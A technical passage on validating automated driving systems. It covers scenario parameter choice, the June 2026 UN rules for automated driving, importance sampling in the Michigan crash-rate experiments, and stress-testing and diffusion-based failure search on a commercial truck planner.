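With ten values each, the three parameters of the regulation's cut-in and the initial gap give 10,000 combinations. The five-parameter statistical version has a million. At ten seconds per run on the 1,000 computers from the earlier sections, the 10,000 runs take less than two minutes and the million nearly three hours. Both are feasible, but neither version includes anything that would affect a camera. De Gelder and Op den Camp expect more detailed simulators to need more parameters, for instance for rain. Adding four to the statistical version, such as rainfall, friction and the direction and height of the sun, would raise the million combinations to ten billion, which would take about three years to run.

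More parameters also make it harder to estimate how often each combination occurs. If engineers divide three parameters into ten intervals each, they get 1,000 cells, and 362 recorded cut-ins can fill at most 36% of them. With five parameters there are 100,000 cells, and more than 99.6% stay empty. Engineers can fit a smooth distribution to the data instead of counting, but then its shape determines the estimated frequency of unrecorded combinations. For this reason, de Gelder and Op den Camp sometimes prefer a simpler description even if its F1 score is lower.

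They recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen parameters that considers the system, the scenario and the pass criterion. They also suggest replaying recorded scenarios alongside the simplified ones to check whether the simplification is still suitable. This check is sensible, but it can only detect errors in recorded situations.

Because the parameters a scenario needs depend on the system being tested, they are harder to choose for learned components. RSS and the regulation's model driver follow a few fixed rules, and they still needed different parameters. A trained planner may react to details of another car's movement that no engineer has thought of, and retraining may change which details matter. Engineers would then have to repeat the comparison for each version. The study did not test perception, because its driver models received the exact positions of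 other vehicles.

### What counts as foreseeable

Applying the regulation's other adjective, "foreseeable", requires limits on the parameter values. De Gelder and Op den Camp cite two studies that use parameter ranges to set such limits, their own from 2023 and one by Nakamura and colleagues (2022) based on real traffic data. The general method is to collect many examples of a manoeuvre, estimate how its parameters are distributed, and choose a cut-off. Combinations beyond the cut-off are too rare to count as reasonably foreseeable.

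Engineers who apply the cut-off to each parameter separately exclude more cut-ins as they add parameters. If they keep the middle 99% of values for each of five independent parameters, about 95% (0.99⁵) of real cut-ins fall within all five ranges. With ten parameters, about 90% do. The ranges also include combinations that hardly ever occur, such as the shortest gap at the highest speed. Engineers can avoid both problems by applying the cut-off to the combined distribution of the parameters, but they need far more data to estimate it.

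As with the PEGASUS recordings, a rare event may be missing only because the sample is too small. By the calculation used there, a kind of cut-in absent from the 2,992 in highD could still make up 0.1% of cut-ins, even if the recordings were a random sample. A fleet that experiences a million cut-ins could then encounter it a thousand times.

Like the PEGASUS database, the ranges also leave out conditions that affect perception. A driver heading west on a winter afternoon can foresee a low sun, but ranges of speeds and gaps don't include it.

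### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum responsible for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum voted twice on identical requirements because there are two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it and voted to add the requirements to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition.

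Neither vote put the rules into effect immediately. The United Nations (2026) issued the official notification of UN Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, on 30 July. The parties have six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Parties to the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting all or part of the rules into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A country that finds it cannot do so must notify the forum and give its reasons.

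Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and lorries, so three motorway scenarios could not have been enough. GlobalAutoRegs records that in March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. The human benchmark remains in general form, requiring an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

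The most detailed requirements for scenarios concern what the manufacturer has to explain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant passages. The manufacturer has to describe:

- how it identifies and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods, for normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system
- how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including those in which the ADS has to start a fallback response, and how it explores the parameter space
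- which methods, metrics and targets it uses to decide that it has covered the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries reasonably well

Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. The safety case does not count as robust unless the tests reasonably cover the foreseeable conditions. Manufacturers can measure coverage by the scenarios they test and by the abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them.

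Foretellix, which has a commercial interest in coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the new rules. This goes further than the passages it quotes, which include real-world testing among the three sources of evidence. But the passages do require an assessor to examine coverage, which is new for a regulation of this scope.

The quoted passages contain no figure for "reasonable" coverage. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on assessing it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Assessors could consider the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and how these depend on each other. According to a footnote, none of the four is enough alone. In a companion proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify their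 choice of scenarios and the total number, but removed references to statistical methods for calculating sample size. In November the working party behind the rules submitted a guidance document to the forum, partly so that authorities would apply the rules in the same way (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Without a common measure, manufacturers can raise their reported coverage by widening the buckets, as in the OpenSCENARIO example. If one authority accepts the wide buckets and another rejects them, the first authority's approval is still valid in both countries under the 1958 agreement. A fixed list of scenarios would make results easier to compare, but manufacturers could tune their systems to it, and no single list would suit both a city bus and a motorway lorry.

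Assessors can run confirmatory tests rather than rely entirely on the manufacturer's own. Under another Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they would take the system's description and safety claims into account when choosing the scenarios. They could run them in simulation, inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. A few such tests can expose a weak safety case, but they would find a rare combination of parameters only by luck.

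The rules also require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. A June 2026 amendment proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make them document what each set of simulation tools covers and what its limits are. For example, a manufacturer whose camera model ignores glare would have to say so, and an assessor could ask for track tests at sunset.

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommended evidence that the chosen parameters don't change the verdicts, but none of the passages that Foretellix quotes specifically requires it. An assessor could still ask for it, because the rules require a check on whether the tests are suitable and relevant. Low sun is a foreseeable condition for almost any ADS that drives by day, so a manufacturer will find it hard to leave out. The manufacturer may also have to test low sun together with a slippery road and a gap of 25 m, depending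 on the coverage metric that it proposes and the assessor accepts.

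## Importance sampling in the Michigan experiments

UN Regulation 185 lists random methods among the ways manufacturers generate scenarios. Random sampling is one way around the combinatorial explosion. Testers draw each run from a model of real traffic, in which every combination of parameters comes up as often as it does on the road, and count the crashes. The number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate accurately depends on how rare crashes are, so a scenario with 31 parameters takes no more runs than one with five if crashes are equally rare. Crashes are very rare for a good system, so an accurate estimate takes many runs. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tried to make crashes common in simulation without distorting the estimated rate.

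### The cost of plain random sampling

Suppose that a system crashes with probability p in each run. If testers make N independent runs and k of them end in a crash, their estimate of p is k/N. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

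For a relative standard error of 10%, Np has to be 100, so the testers need

N ≈ 100/p

runs. In other words, they have to see about 100 crashes. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten: a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁸ samples. It also explains Kalra and Paddock's 96 deaths for estimating a death rate to within 20%, because a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

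In the Michigan experiments, one simulated car had a 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ probability of crashing on a 400 m stretch of highway. Estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 630 million runs, or 73 days on 1,000 computers at ten seconds per run. The same estimate for a car a thousand times safer would take 200 years.

### Drawing dangerous cases more often

In importance sampling, testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the natural probability of a case x, and let q(x) be the probability with which the testers draw it. Statisticians call q the proposal distribution. Each run gets the weight

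W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimate of the crash probability is the sum of the weights of all runs that crashed, divided by N. To see why this works, let I(x) be 1 if case x ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The average contribution of a run is

Σ q(x) × I(x) × P(x)/q(x) = Σ P(x) × I(x) = p

The proposal cancels out, so the estimator is unbiased. Its average over many repetitions of the whole test programme is the true probability. The cancellation requires the proposal q(x) to be greater than zero for every case that can occur and ends in a crash.

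Suppose that the dangerous version of the cut-in, with a short gap, a slippery road and a low sun, makes up one in 10,000 cut-ins, and that the system always crashes in this version and never in any other. Plain sampling needs a million runs to estimate the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If the testers instead draw the dangerous version half the time, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 runs crash, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001. This estimate also has a relative standard error of 10%, but it needs only 100 runs.

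The ideal proposal distribution would draw only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

The testers in this example knew where the failures were. Suppose that the system also crashes whenever the car cutting in is towing a low trailer, which happens in three of 10,000 cut-ins. The true crash probability is now 0.0004. The testers haven't thought of trailers, and their proposal produces one only once in a million runs, so they will almost certainly not see one in 1,000 runs. They will report a crash probability of about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value, with a relative standard error of 3%. The standard error won't reflect the missed crashes, because the testers calculate it from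 the same 1,000 runs.

The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all programmes is correct, but practically no single programme gives an estimate close to that average. About one programme in a thousand would include a trailer, whose weight is 0.0003/0.000001 = 300, and that programme's estimate would jump to 0.3. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the large weights can make the estimator collapse.

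In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) limit the weights with a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share of the runs comes from the natural distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate can't jump to 0.3. But trailers then appear in only about 0.015% of runs, so a programme of 1,000 runs still misses them 86% of the time.

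Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the failure probability that holds at a chosen confidence level for any finite number of runs. In a simple braking scenario with adaptive cruise control, this limit approached the true value faster than the usual limit for plain sampling. But it has to allow for failures that sampling from the proposal distribution missed, so at 95% confidence and with weights of up to 2, their formula adds about 17/N to the estimate after N runs. After 1,000 runs, this margin is 1.7%, more than 40 times the true crash probability in the example.

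### Weights in many dimensions

Even a proposal that covers every failure can give useless weights if it changes too many parameters. Suppose that a scenario has d independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proposal shifts every mean to 0.5. The weight for a single input x is

exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) = exp(0.125 − 0.5x)

Under the proposal, this weight averages 1, and its square averages exp(0.25), or 1.28. The weights of independent inputs multiply, so the average squared weight for d inputs, called the second moment, is exp(0.25d):

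| Inputs shifted | Second moment of the weights | Value of a million runs, in plain runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 290,000 |
| 20 | 148 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | less than one |

The last column is the number of runs divided by the second moment, a common rule of thumb for how much information the weighted runs contain. With 100 inputs, the average weight is still 1, but half of all runs have a weight below 0.000004. On average, half of the total weight comes from runs of a kind that occurs once in 3.5 million.

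The crash estimate uses only the weights of runs that crash, so a shift aimed accurately at the crashes can work much better than expected from the table. Shifting inputs that don't affect crashes only makes the estimate less precise. If crashes depend on five inputs and the proposal also shifts 95 others, those extra shifts multiply the second moment of the estimate by about 20 billion.

Traffic has far more than 100 inputs if every decision by every driver counts as one. At 30 m/s, a car takes 13 seconds to cover 400 m. If eight drivers around it each make a decision every tenth of a second, together they make more than 1,000 decisions in that time.

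### A learned driver on Interstate 80

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) made early use of importance sampling to test complete learned driving policies, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into driving commands. They simulated six cars on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They tested two policies, one that relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and one that also received camera images rendered by the simulator. The policy being tested drove one car, and networks trained to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic controlled the other five.

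The scenario had about 500 parameters, 404 of which were numbers inside the network that imitated human drivers, so each random draw produced slightly different driving habits. The rest described the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (TTC) fell below a threshold.

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a proposal. A program runs thousands of simulations, picks the most dangerous ones (here the worst 1%), shifts the proposal towards them and starts again. To keep the weights stable in so many dimensions, the researchers let the average of each of the 404 numbers move by no more than 0.01. In the resulting proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster.

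This proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, a small gain for events that may be a million times too rare. The search for the proposal also required extra simulations. For the lidar policy, it took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations before the 100,000 used for the estimate.

The estimates also tended to be low. For the camera policy, importance sampling gave a lower probability than the same number of plain runs at all four thresholds. At one threshold, it gave 1.9 dangerous events per 10,000 runs, compared with 4.3 from plain runs, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. For the lidar policy, one estimate was also about 2.5 standard errors below a baseline of 1.3 million plain runs. These comparisons are not independent, because a run that falls below the strictest threshold also counts at the others. Still, a proposal distribution that misses some of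 the dangerous situations would produce this pattern.

### Changing one decision at a time

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reported a much larger gain from changing as few decisions as possible. They began with a model of normal traffic based on two large datasets of everyday driving recorded in University of Michigan programmes. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each background vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, and 31 levels of braking or acceleration. Drawing from these probabilities reproduces ordinary traffic, including its occasional crashes. The researchers had to replace the standard driver models in their simulator, SUMO, because those never crash.

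A criticality metric then checks at each step whether a crash could happen within about a second. If not, all vehicles follow the traffic model. If a crash is possible, the metric selects one vehicle and one dangerous manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries it out. The other vehicles still follow the traffic model.

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all decisions in it, nearly all of which are exactly 1. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in at a certain moment with a probability of 0.0001, and the network raises this probability to 0.1. If the driver cuts in, the weight of the decision is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If not, the weight is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. A run that ends in a crash after one such cut-in and two similar moments when the driver didn't cut in has a weight of 0.001 × 1.11², or about 0.0012, so it adds 0.0012 crashes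 to the total instead of one.

The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every moment in traffic is irrelevant to any crash and adds only noise to the training. Feng and colleagues therefore used a method they call dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and connects the remaining ones. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 28 time steps later another car changed lanes and caused a collision. The method links these two manoeuvres directly.

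Removing a time step does not bias the training if no manoeuvre at that step would change the probability of a crash, because the step contributes zero on average. In a preliminary experiment, in which a network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the researchers removed 99.3% of the time steps from the training data. The network learned to cause crashes from the reduced data but not from the full data. The simulated drives still include the uneventful time steps.

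Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance of the crash-rate estimate, because counting crashes is not enough when the goal is to estimate their rate. A run without a crash receives zero, and a run with a crash receives a penalty that grows with the run's weight. The network can reduce the penalty by making the manoeuvres that lead to crashes more probable, which lowers the weights of those runs. If it also generated its own training runs, it could reduce the penalty by steering traffic away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. When the researchers let the network generate its own training runs, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training runs with a fixed rule, under which the selected vehicle carries out the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

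### A thousand to a hundred thousand times faster

Feng and colleagues compared how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate p to within 30% at 90% confidence. Plain sampling needs about 30/p tests.

| Experiment | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
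| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The two-lane highway experiment provides the best evidence that the weights work, because the researchers also simulated 234 million runs there with natural traffic. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those in natural traffic to within the experiment's precision. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100, because the weights varied from crash to crash. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough instead of 91,000. The researchers also used the trained traffic, without retraining it, to test a second simulated driving system, and testing was about 1,000 times faster.

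The test-track experiments used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS. It drove on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, the university's test facility. All the other vehicles were virtual. A radio link sent their positions to the car, which reacted as if the vehicles were real, so the tests could include collisions without damaging anything.

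The speed-up of more than 100,000 on the tracks calls for more caution than the simulated results. The researchers used a simpler traffic model there to keep the number of laps manageable. They calculated the figures of 21 and 25 million plain tests and could not check them by driving. Reaching this precision in 117 tests is possible only if at least a fifth of them end in a virtual collision, so the estimate may rest on as few as two dozen crashes. With so few crashes, the tests could easily have missed a rare type of failure. The table also leaves out the training of the network, which ran on 500 processor cores.

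### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) named the underlying problem. Driving involves a huge number of variables, and dangerous events are so rare among their combinations that almost all driving data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng define the rarity r of an event with probability P as −log₁₀ P, so an event with a probability of one in a million has a rarity of 6. Under certain assumptions, the variance of a network's training signal is at least 10ʳ times higher with all the data than with the rare events alone. This minimum grows exponentially with r, or equivalently in proportion to 1/P, as does the number of samples that plain random sampling needs.

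The rarity of dangerous events makes driving systems harder to train as well as to test. According to Liu and Feng, ordinary examples in the data for safety-critical perception often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data can usually handle only ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as systems improve, because safer systems produce fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng suggest collecting or generating more rare events, building models that generalise better from little data, and reducing the number of dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors.

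To use only the rare events, a method must be able to recognise them, which Liu and Feng concede is difficult and depends on the task. The metric in the 2023 method relies on the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it would probably not flag the moment when a car brakes for a road sign in ISO's example. Traffic would then behave naturally. A resulting crash would still count towards the estimate, but it would occur no more often than in plain sampling, so the method would lose its advantage for this kind of failure.

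Such failures may make up a substantial share of the total. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should not concentrate on extreme cases alone. A proposal distribution that makes other drivers more aggressive helps least with failures that don't require anyone else to do anything wrong.

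### Autoware at Mcity

The Michigan group has since built the method into TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). TeraSim adds pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks, and lets testers adjust the probability of each dangerous behaviour until the overall crash rate matches accident statistics. The group used it to test Autoware.Universe, the current version of Autoware, on a virtual copy of Mcity and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles.

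The group's latest results, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), put the crash rate at 3.01 per 1,000 miles after about 3,500 simulated laps. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The simulation also revealed errors that nobody had written a scenario for. In one case, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck when another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

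Autoware's crashes weren't rare, so these results provide little evidence of how well importance sampling copes with truly rare failures. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, plain sampling would reach a 10% standard error after about 33,000 simulated miles, which 1,000 computers simulating driving in real time at 20 miles per hour would cover in less than two hours. Importance sampling is needed for systems that crash once per million miles or less often, and the Michigan group has not published such a test of a commercial ADS. It did test a Tesla Model 3 on the real track against a dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten tests using its own sensors. Even if those ten tests had been a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than 26% of the time.

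Other researchers have worked on the problem of many dimensions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several proposal distributions, so that each can cover a different failure region, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. A crash probability of 10⁻⁷ for 400 m of highway is far below that range. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for industry, practitioners said they already used subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, testers first estimate how often the TTC falls below three seconds, then how often it also falls below two in those cases, and multiply the probabilities. The practitioners considered the large number of dimensions a key limitation of such methods. These methods also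 require a measure that worsens gradually before a crash, and TTC may give no early sign that a detector is about to miss a pedestrian.

The Michigan group has also used its simulated traffic to train driving systems. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, described a "seesaw problem" in which training that fixes one fault later brings out another. A system trained and tested in the same kind of simulated traffic may do better in the test than among drivers who behave differently from the simulated ones.

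### A crash rate for the simulated world

Importance sampling removes the distortion that the testers introduced, but it can't correct an error in the traffic model, because the weights use that model's natural probabilities P(x). If aggressive cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the model, the estimate includes only half the crashes they cause, however many runs the testers make.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues checked their model of Mcity by comparing its simulated human drivers with accident records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan had 3.00. The rates agree partly because the model was adjusted to such statistics. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people, who may behave differently around an automated car.

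A crash rate from such a test describes one version of the software in one simulated world. For Autoware, the 21 million plain tests calculated for Mcity in 2023 imply about 1.4 crashes per million test drives, while the 2026 estimate is about 3,000 per million miles. Both the Autoware version and the traffic model had changed in between, so neither alone explains the difference.

In all these experiments, the random parameters described motion but not appearance. Feng and colleagues wrote that, of the six layers in the PEGASUS model, they had mainly covered roads and moving objects, and that weather could be added once enough data were available. Their car on the test tracks received the positions of other vehicles by radio. In the 2025 and 2026 estimates, Autoware received the true positions of all objects. O'Kelly and colleagues did give one policy rendered images, but their random parameters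 did not include sun, rain or clothing. A system could therefore have a very low crash rate in any of these tests and still fail to detect a car against a low sun.

Adding appearance parameters makes the weights harder to calculate. To calculate P(x), testers need to know, for example, how often a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a sunlit hedge while the road is wet. Traffic recordings that list only positions and speeds don't include this information, and recordings with images would contain few examples of any one combination. Without P(x), testers can still search for failures, but they can't use them to estimate a crash rate.

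## Searching for failures in a commercial truck system

Search algorithms look for combinations of conditions that make an automated vehicle crash, using the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Researchers had tried most of these algorithms only on simple driver models, which crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports a search on commercial software by a team from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks. The team gave a simulated truck false positions for a nearby car and searched for the errors that led to a collision.

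### A cut-in with the wrong position

In the main scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. The truck's planner generates possible paths, selects among them using a hierarchy of rules and refines the result by mathematical optimisation. Safety functions can override the planner. To imitate the mistakes of real sensors and detectors, the researchers added an error to the car's position at every time step before the truck's software received it.

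Each error came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation was 1 m plus 2% of the distance for lengthwise errors, and about 0.2 m for sideways errors. A car 50 m ahead would therefore typically appear about 2 m too near or too far away. Warner and colleagues intended this as an upper limit on the errors a perception system may make, so they didn't have to measure a particular sensor.

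They first drew the errors at random. The truck never hit the car in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. For comparison, they tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following another vehicle, and it crashed in 40% of its random runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) chooses the errors with reinforcement learning, which the Michigan group also used. At each time step, a neural network (the policy) receives the simulation's state and picks an error. The simulator then advances one step, and the program calculates a reward. Researchers first used AST on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the results contributed to the system's certification.

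The reward has to favour collisions, but only those that plausible errors can cause. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out its general form. In the truck study, the program adds up these amounts:

- log p(a) for each time step without a collision, where p(a) is the probability density of the error a
- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −α − c × d if the run ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles

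Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum over all steps measures how likely the whole sequence of errors is. In the main experiment, α was 5,000 and c was 1,000. If a run has ordinary errors with a total log-probability of −1,500 and the truck passes the car at a distance of 2 m, the reward is −1,500 − 5,000 − 2,000 = −8,500. If a run has much less likely errors, with a total of −3,000, but ends in a collision, the reward is −3,000. The policy therefore learns to cause collisions first. Among collisions, the reward is highest for those with the most likely errors.

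The logarithm also discourages single huge errors. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a sideways error of 0.8 m lowers the total by 8 compared with no error, the same reduction as four errors of 0.4 m. If a few moderate errors can cause the same collision, a policy that uses them will usually get a higher total.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that this part of the reward may lead a policy to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. The distance term counteracts this by penalizing near misses less than wide ones, but using it requires knowing in advance that distance is a useful guide. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems in which rewards give little guidance, and found collisions with a pedestrian that other reinforcement learning methods missed.

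### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduced diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model to produce many different sequences of errors that end in a collision. To train a diffusion model, a program gradually adds random noise to example sequences until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new sequences.

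DiFS also needs a robustness measure, a number that says how far a run was from failing. The truck study used the smallest distance between the vehicles. The method works as follows:

1. Draw error sequences from the natural distribution, simulate them, and train the diffusion model on the sequences and their robustness values.
2. Ask the model for sequences with lower robustness, somewhere between the current threshold and a collision.
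3. Simulate these sequences and lower the threshold so that a fixed share of them, 30% in the truck study, falls below it.
4. Retrain the model on all sequences below the threshold, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches a collision.

Although no term in the training directly rewards likely errors, the sequences stay plausible because the model starts from natural errors and then learns from the generated sequences that came closest to a collision. This method only approximates the true distribution of failures, and mistakes in one round can carry over into the next.

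### Collisions and their patterns

| Method | Training runs | Collisions in training | Test runs | Collisions in test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | – | – | 2,000 | 0 |
| AST | 1,000 | 877 | 300 | about 284 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 24 | 300 | 9 |

AST and DiFS both found collisions, while random sampling found none despite using more runs. At cloud prices, each collision found in the test runs cost about 2 cents with AST and 52 cents with DiFS. These figures exclude the tuning of AST, for which the researchers tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs each, or 4,500 runs in total. With two of the learning rates, only 3% of runs ended in a collision, so a tester who started with one of them might have concluded that the truck was very hard to crash.

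The truck simulator's time limit allowed only 1,000 simulations, far too few to show how well DiFS can perform. Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 per problem.

AST found more collisions, but they were much less likely. The errors in its test runs had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. If these are natural logarithms, the difference is a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length, but AST evidently did not find the truck's most likely failure, which it was designed to find.

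Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions that DiFS found as unavoidable, because the truck would at some point have needed to brake harder than 7 m/s², more than they considered possible. They classed the other five as planner failures. However, the need to brake that hard shows only that it was too late at that moment, not whether the truck could have reacted earlier.

They applied principal component analysis to 300 failures from AST to find out what the collisions had in common. Like the singular value decomposition that de Gelder and Op den Camp used for recorded cut-ins, this method reduces each error sequence to a few typical patterns. The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern in every failure. The lengthwise errors varied more, and their first three patterns explained only 40% of the variance. Errors shortly before the collision mattered most.

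Warner and colleagues concluded that lengthwise errors affect the outcome more than sideways ones. The variance doesn't show this, because an error that every collision requires would also vary little between failures. Their results suggest that sideways errors are of this kind, since a collision required errors that shifted the car to the left. AST also shifted the car to the right beforehand, which was unnecessary.

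A clustering algorithm sorted the patterns into three groups, and the researchers converted each group back into a typical error sequence. The truck crashed in every scenario where they replayed these sequences, so developers can use the sequences to check whether a repair has worked. All three groups come from AST, which tends to find similar failures repeatedly, so the truck may also fail in other ways.

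### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

AST made the truck crash in 95% of test runs, but this figure does not measure how often the truck would crash on the road. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Developers who want to repair a system need to know the failures, while a regulator deciding on its release also needs the probability. To estimate that probability from a search, testers have to reweight the results, as in importance sampling. Warner and colleagues did not calculate a probability of failure, despite the title of their paper.

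Finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure, as Koren and colleagues point out, but it doesn't limit their sum. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and there are a million others half as likely, the total is one in 2,000. Some methods start by estimating the total probability of failure instead. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes one such method, Bayesian Safety Validation, which maps the whole failure region and finds individual failures in the process.

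A test that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. By the formula from the first section, 2,000 random runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the truck crashes in less than 0.15% of such cut-ins, or one in 670. Failures can be far rarer than that, even for a simple system. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with noisy sensors at a junction where another vehicle could arrive from any of four directions. In 707.2 million random runs for one direction, they found 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. A tester who stopped after 2,000 runs would have had a 99.7% chance of seeing no collisions.

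Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate required of safety-critical systems at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this by random testing would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 34 years on 1,000 computers running in real time.

If a search finds nothing, testers don't even get an upper limit, because the search didn't choose its runs at random. Wang and colleagues also ran the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues had used on the motorway, for about 32 hours on the same direction of the junction. It found no collisions, although the random runs had already shown that they existed, so the search had missed them. With a diffusion model, 21% of the generated sequences ended in a collision.

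### Grids, surrogate models and evolution

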